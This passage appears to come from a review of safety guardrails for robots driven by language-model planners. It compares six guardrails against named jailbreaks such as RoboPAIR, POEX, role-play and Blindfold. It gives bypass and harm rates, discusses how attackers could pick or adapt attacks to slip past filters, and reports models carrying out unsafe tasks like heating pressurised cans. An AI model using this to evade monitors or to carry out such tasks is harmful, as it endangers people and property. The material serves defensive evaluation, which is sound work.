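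They also tried a separate vision-language model that monitored the scene and could make the robot hold still. It recognised 77% of the dangerous tasks on average and wrongly stopped 10% of the safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but none of the threats to property, such as throwing away a wallet. The arm moves in much the same way when throwing away rubbish, so the model would have had to recognise that the owner wanted to keep the wallet.

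## October 2026: six guardrails tested against the same attacks

Most of the guardrails described so far scored well in their own designers' tests. These scores don't show which guardrail is best, because each team chose its own planner, tasks, attacks and measure of success. Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a wheeled inspection robot. Choi and colleagues tested EMBGuard on photographs and household accidents, and Wang, Zhao and Zhang tested MADRA on plain requests. Neither of these last two tests included jailbreaks. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists other defences tested in different environments, some only in simulation and some also on real robots.

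In May 2026, Yeke and colleagues began work on a common test by running RoboGuard and a safety prompt from Google against the same four attacks. They measured how often the planner accepted requests, but did not measure harm. With RoboGuard, the planner accepted fewer of RoboPAIR's requests, in one set 31% instead of 81%, but RoboGuard made no difference to the rewording attack in any of the six sets. Yeke and colleagues note that when RoboGuard translates a request into robot calls, it can drop the words that make the request dangerous, such as "boiling" or "violently".

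In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a broader comparison that ran the plans in a household simulator. They kept the planner fixed and changed only the guardrail. Their 300 unsafe and 300 safe instructions came from SafeAgentBench, and the simulated robot had 17 skills. GPT-4o wrote the plans in the main test, and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in a second. The attacks were the three from *BadRobot*, POEX and RoboPAIR.

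The comparison measures protection in two ways. The bypass rate is the share of harmful episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes. The hazard success rate is the share in which the harm occurs, and it is usually lower because a robot can fail at a harmful task even when nothing stops it. If the benchmark specifies how the objects should end up, a program checks them in the simulator. Otherwise, GPT-4o judges from the list of executed actions whether the harm occurred.

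### Protection, usefulness and delay

Each cell gives the result with GPT-4o, then with DeepSeek-V3.2. The dashes stand for values that the paper gives only in a chart.

| Guardrail and what it checks | Hazard success rate | Safe requests blocked | Safe tasks completed | Running time (no guardrail = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.74% / 41.91% | 0% / 0% | 64.77% / 61.87% | 1 / 1 |
| Llama Guard, request | 20.10% / 17.69% | 2.68% / 2.68% | – / 59.20% | 0.96–1.15 / 0.91–2.22 |
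| EMBGuard, plan | 19.62% / 18.21% | 31.10% / 26.76% | 45.82% / 45.15% | 0.96–1.15 / 0.91–2.22 |
| MADRA, request | 13.41% / 24.60% | – / 5.67% | – / – | 2.67 / 4.70 |
| RoboGuard, plan | 23.85% / 23.70% | – / 3.34% | – / – | 2.77 / 15.05 |
| AgentSpec, each action | 35.55% / 31.56% | 3.36% / 3.68% | 63.76% / – | 1.03 / just over 1 |
| RoboSafe, each action | 5.75% / 15.07% | 91.00% / 74.92% | 11.33% / 20.74% | 4.45 / 20.40 |

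RoboSafe prevented the most harm with both planners, but it refused nine chores out of ten, and few people would keep a robot that did that. AgentSpec barely interfered with the robot's work, but more than a third of the attacks on GPT-4o still ended in harm. Llama Guard, which checks only the text of the request, comes closest to a usable compromise. It more than halved the harm and blocked fewer than 3% of the safe requests, though a household making 1,000 safe requests a month would still have about 27 refused.

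MADRA came second on protection with GPT-4o but fell to the middle with DeepSeek, where it missed 61% of the role-play requests instead of 30%. The change in debating models is a more likely explanation than the one Wang and colleagues give, since MADRA's results had already varied a great deal with the choice of debaters. They say that role-play and RoboPAIR both rework the request against the particular planner. RoboPAIR does, but role-play is a fixed template, and Llama Guard missed 38% of the role-play requests in both tests, as would be expected if the texts were the same.

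Wang and colleagues also rank the guardrails by averaging five scores: two for protection, two for usefulness and one for speed. Llama Guard, applied to the request, ranks first with both planners, and RoboSafe ranks last. This ranking depends on weighting the five scores equally, and an owner who cared only about preventing harm would rank RoboSafe first.

The comparison has no figures for unsafe requests without a jailbreak, so it doesn't show how much difference the attacks made. They may have made little, because in *RoboSafe*, unguarded robots with GPT-4o carried out 84% of the plain unsafe instructions from the same benchmark. Many of these instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop, describe accidents that a planner seldom refuses to cause. The comparison therefore partly tests how well guardrails recognise household hazards, however the request is worded.

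### How the results differ from the designers' own

RoboSafe's results changed the most. Its guarded robots completed 89% of the safe tasks in its designers' test but only 11% in the common test, even though the designers used the same benchmark and simulator, with GPT-4o as the planner. The rest of the robot's software must have differed, because even the unguarded robots completed 96% of the safe tasks in the designers' test and only 65% in the common one. RoboSafe's model writes new checks for each scene, so a different guardrail model or different examples in its memory could also make the checks much stricter. Wang and colleagues blame oversensitive checks but don't identify the cause of the difference.

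AgentSpec's results are easier to reconcile, because its protection depends on who writes the rules. It reduced harm by about a quarter in the shared test and by about a fifth in *RoboSafe*. Without rules written for the specific hazards, an owner shouldn't expect the complete protection that Wang, Poskitt and Sun achieved.

RoboGuard let 2.3% of RoboPAIR's attacks through in its designers' simulations and 29% in the common test. The designers' robot mostly drove around and looked at things, and three broad rules covered what could go wrong. The household robot in the common test also heats, pours, drops and switches things on, so RoboGuard's model has many more ways to miss a hazard or write the wrong formula.

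### Early and late checks

Guardrails stop attacks soonest when they check the request before the robot plans anything. Episodes in which Llama Guard stopped an attack at that stage took 2% to 6% as long as the same task without a guardrail. When it stopped an attack by reading the plan, the episode took 30% to 88% as long, because the planner had already generated the plan. Episodes took 51% to 115% as long when AgentSpec intercepted the attack and 86% to 261% as long when RoboSafe did. By the time either guardrail intervened, the robot had often carried out part of the plan.

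Wang and colleagues recommend early checks where response time matters. But the results of these checks, which read the request, depend more on the attacker's wording than those of checks that read the plan. Llama Guard missed 15% to 67% of attacks when it read the request, depending on the type of attack, and 41% to 48% when it read the plan. This supports the argument that a plan is harder to disguise than a request. But reading the plan also raised Llama Guard's false positive rate from 2.68% to 21.67%, possibly because actions such as slicing or switching on a stove sound more dangerous when they appear alone in a list.

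### What the checks cost

The running times in the table include episodes that a guardrail cut short, so a guardrail that blocks a lot can appear fast. Wang and colleagues therefore also timed the guardrails alone on the safe tasks. AgentSpec, which only compares text and object states with its rules, took almost no time. Llama Guard and EMBGuard took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task, RoboGuard 7.59, MADRA 9.72 and RoboSafe 22.81.

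A rule-based guardrail is therefore not necessarily fast. RoboGuard and RoboSafe both enforce explicit rules, but a large language model has to write those rules for the scene, and that takes most of the time. The 22.81 seconds also confirm that the 0.02 seconds per action reported in RoboSafe's own paper can't be the full delay, since a household task would need more than a thousand actions to reach that total.

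### Why pictures made the filters worse

Wang and colleagues ran Llama Guard and EMBGuard with text alone and again with the robot's camera image added. Both filters missed more attacks with the image, whether they checked the request or the plan and whichever planner the robot used. This is surprising, since the danger of a request often depends on the scene. The table shows the results for the plan checks with GPT-4o.

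| Filter | Attacks flagged, text → text and image | Safe requests flagged, text → text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 55.58% → 33.89% | 21.67% → 11.71% |
| EMBGuard | 61.96% → 33.77% | 31.10% → 19.40% |

The filters also raised fewer false alarms with the image, so they had become more lenient in general. Correct and false alarms both fell by roughly two-fifths. If the image had helped the filters tell danger from safety, false alarms would have fallen much more than correct ones.

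Wang and colleagues suspect that a picture of ordinary household objects dilutes the warning signs in the text. The hazard may also often be out of view, because the robot hasn't yet opened the cupboard or turned towards the stove. The result is most surprising for EMBGuard, which Choi and colleagues built to judge an action against an image. But they trained it on photorealistic pictures paired with single actions, while the common test used simulator images paired with whole requests or plans. They also left the model's image-processing part unchanged during training, because adapting it made the explanations of hazards worse. The finding is good evidence against simply adding a camera image to these two filters, but weaker evidence about filters trained on what a particular robot sees.

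### RoboGuard's missing interventions

RoboGuard's reported bypass rate and hazard success rate with GPT-4o are inconsistent. The bypass rate was 82.05%, so RoboGuard intervened in 17.95% of the episodes. Even if every intervention prevented harm that would otherwise have happened, the hazard success rate could only have fallen from 47.74% to 29.79%, but Wang and colleagues report 23.85%.

They credit replanning, in which RoboGuard returns a rejected plan and the planner writes another. They say this can steer the robot away from harm "even when a violation is not detected at first". But RoboGuard has no reason to reject a plan until it detects a violation, and a rejection is an intervention by the paper's definition. So in the other 82% of episodes, the first plan should have run as it would have without a guardrail.

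The gap is wider with DeepSeek. RoboGuard intervened in 7.33% of those episodes, which could have lowered harm from 41.91% to 34.58% at best, but the reported figure is 23.70%. Reported harm was lower than the definition allows for all five attacks with both planners, so this is unlikely to be chance. No other guardrail's average scores break this limit.

The cause may be how the researchers counted. In their discussion of timing, they write that each rejected plan leads to another round of planning "before the episode is finally stopped". They may have counted an episode as intercepted only if RoboGuard ended it, and as bypassed if RoboGuard rejected one plan and accepted the next. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains how they classified such episodes. If they did count this way, RoboGuard intervened in at least 24% of the episodes with GPT-4o and 18% with DeepSeek, and its bypass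 rate isn't comparable with the others.

Connecting RoboGuard may also have changed something else, such as the information the planner received. If so, RoboGuard's rules would not explain all of the reduction in harm. The hazard success rate is the more reliable of the two scores because it doesn't depend on how the researchers counted interventions.

### Attacks that did not aim at the guardrails

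Without a guardrail, RoboPAIR led to harm in 49.66% of the episodes, although it had succeeded in every trial in 2024. GPT-4o also controlled the Jackal in 2024, so the choice of language model can't explain the difference. The tasks and the planning set-up differed. In 2024 the researchers chose seven tasks to suit each robot, and several amounted to a short walk or drive. The household robot had to find, pick up and operate objects by following a full sequence of actions that the planner wrote.

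The test of success was stricter too. Some of the published successes on the Jackal ended in a message to the user, while the common test required the harm to appear in the simulator or in the record of actions. The household robot completed only 65% of the safe tasks even without a guardrail. If the harmful tasks were about as difficult, a 49.66% success rate means RoboPAIR got the planner to comply about three-quarters of the time.

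Wang and colleagues aimed all five attacks at the planner and adapted none of them to a guardrail. A real attacker could at least try several attacks and keep the one that works best. The table shows how much difference that would make with GPT-4o.

| Guardrail and what it checks | Harm, average of five attacks | Harm, most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, request | 20.10% | 32.67% (POEX) |
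| Llama Guard, plan | 21.18% | 23.99% (role-play) |
| EMBGuard, request | 19.72% | 35.35% (RoboPAIR) |
| EMBGuard, plan | 19.62% | 22.82% (role-play) |
| MADRA, request | 13.41% | 18.67% (role-play) |
| RoboGuard, plan | 23.85% | 29.35% (RoboPAIR) |
| AgentSpec, each action | 35.55% | 41.84% (role-play) |
| RoboSafe, each action | 5.75% | 11.99% (forced command) |

Llama Guard appears to perform equally well on average whether it reads the request or the plan, but an attacker gains less from choosing among the attacks when the guardrail reads the plan. An attacker who could also see a guardrail's verdicts and revise the request would probably do even better. RoboGuard's designers tested this, and harm rose only from 2.3% to 5.2%, but there is no comparable figure for the other guardrails in this test.

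Wang and colleagues cite Blindfold, which gives the robot a series of ordinary steps, but did not include it in their tests. This probably makes the filters that read requests look more effective than they are. When Huang and colleagues tested Llama Guard against Blindfold, 86% of the requests passed. RoboSafe might do better because it checks actions against the scene, but nobody seems to have tested this.

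### Planners released in 2026

The evidence comparing the six guardrails comes from two models, GPT-4o from 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from late 2025. Yeke and colleagues ran RoboGuard with the newer Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, but they measured only acceptance. No published study appears to have tested the other five guardrails on a planner released in 2026.

Newer planners still need guardrails. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models five unsafe tasks, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster, with little or no attempt to trick them. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, 25% of requests for robot code, and 19% of requests to move a simulated arm directly. Six of the models were also given direct control of a real robot, and they refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but none of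 its trials on the real robot.

In those trials the models often identified an object correctly but did not account for what would happen to it. In the 174 runs where a model agreed to put a can of compressed air on a burner, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these dangers when asked in text. This is a point in favour of separate guardrails, because a model that only has to judge an action in words may flag a danger that it misses while controlling the arm.

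A guardrail designed for current planners gives some support to that idea. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, gave the planner a written safety policy and added checks on the request, on each action, and on opening the gripper or pouring. A small, fast model makes each check by scoring the safety of what the camera images show. The table shows the results for 92 simulated tasks, each run three times, without and with LEASH. "Harm" includes dangerous near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, and a correct refusal counts as a safe success.

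| Planner | Runs with harm | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% → 0% | 78.99% → 80.80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% → 1.45% | 72.10% → 78.62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% → 5.80% | 75.00% → 79.71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% → 12.68% | 23.19% → 51.09% |

LEASH reduced harm without making the robots less useful, which none of the six older guardrails did in the common test. But the results aren't directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH mostly on ordinary requests with a hidden hazard, along with some written instructions planted in the scene, and used none of the five jailbreaks. They also didn't test the policy and the checks separately. Both seem to have mattered, since their records show that the first check blocked about half of the unsafe requests and the planner, which had read the policy, refused the rest.

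LEASH increased the running time by only 1.66%, from 245 seconds per task to 249, largely because these planners are so slow. RoboGuard added about twice as many seconds in the common test, but that nearly tripled the running time. Percentage increases are therefore a poor way to compare guardrails across different planners.

On a real arm with LEASH, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each caused no harm in 13 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 20%. The two tasks that all four failed to complete were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had seldom declined such tasks. With Grok 4.7 as the planner, the number of tasks that ended in harm fell from 10 to 5 of the 13, and the remaining harm was partly due to its unstable movements.

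Zhu and colleagues also tested two commercial services that control robots over the internet, both released in 2026, on a smaller set of simulated tasks. The Dream API caused no harm but succeeded safely in only 28% of its runs. PokeBot's RoboAPI caused harm in 59% of its runs and never succeeded safely. The researchers couldn't add LEASH to either service, because both return only finished actions and customers can't change the software that produces them.
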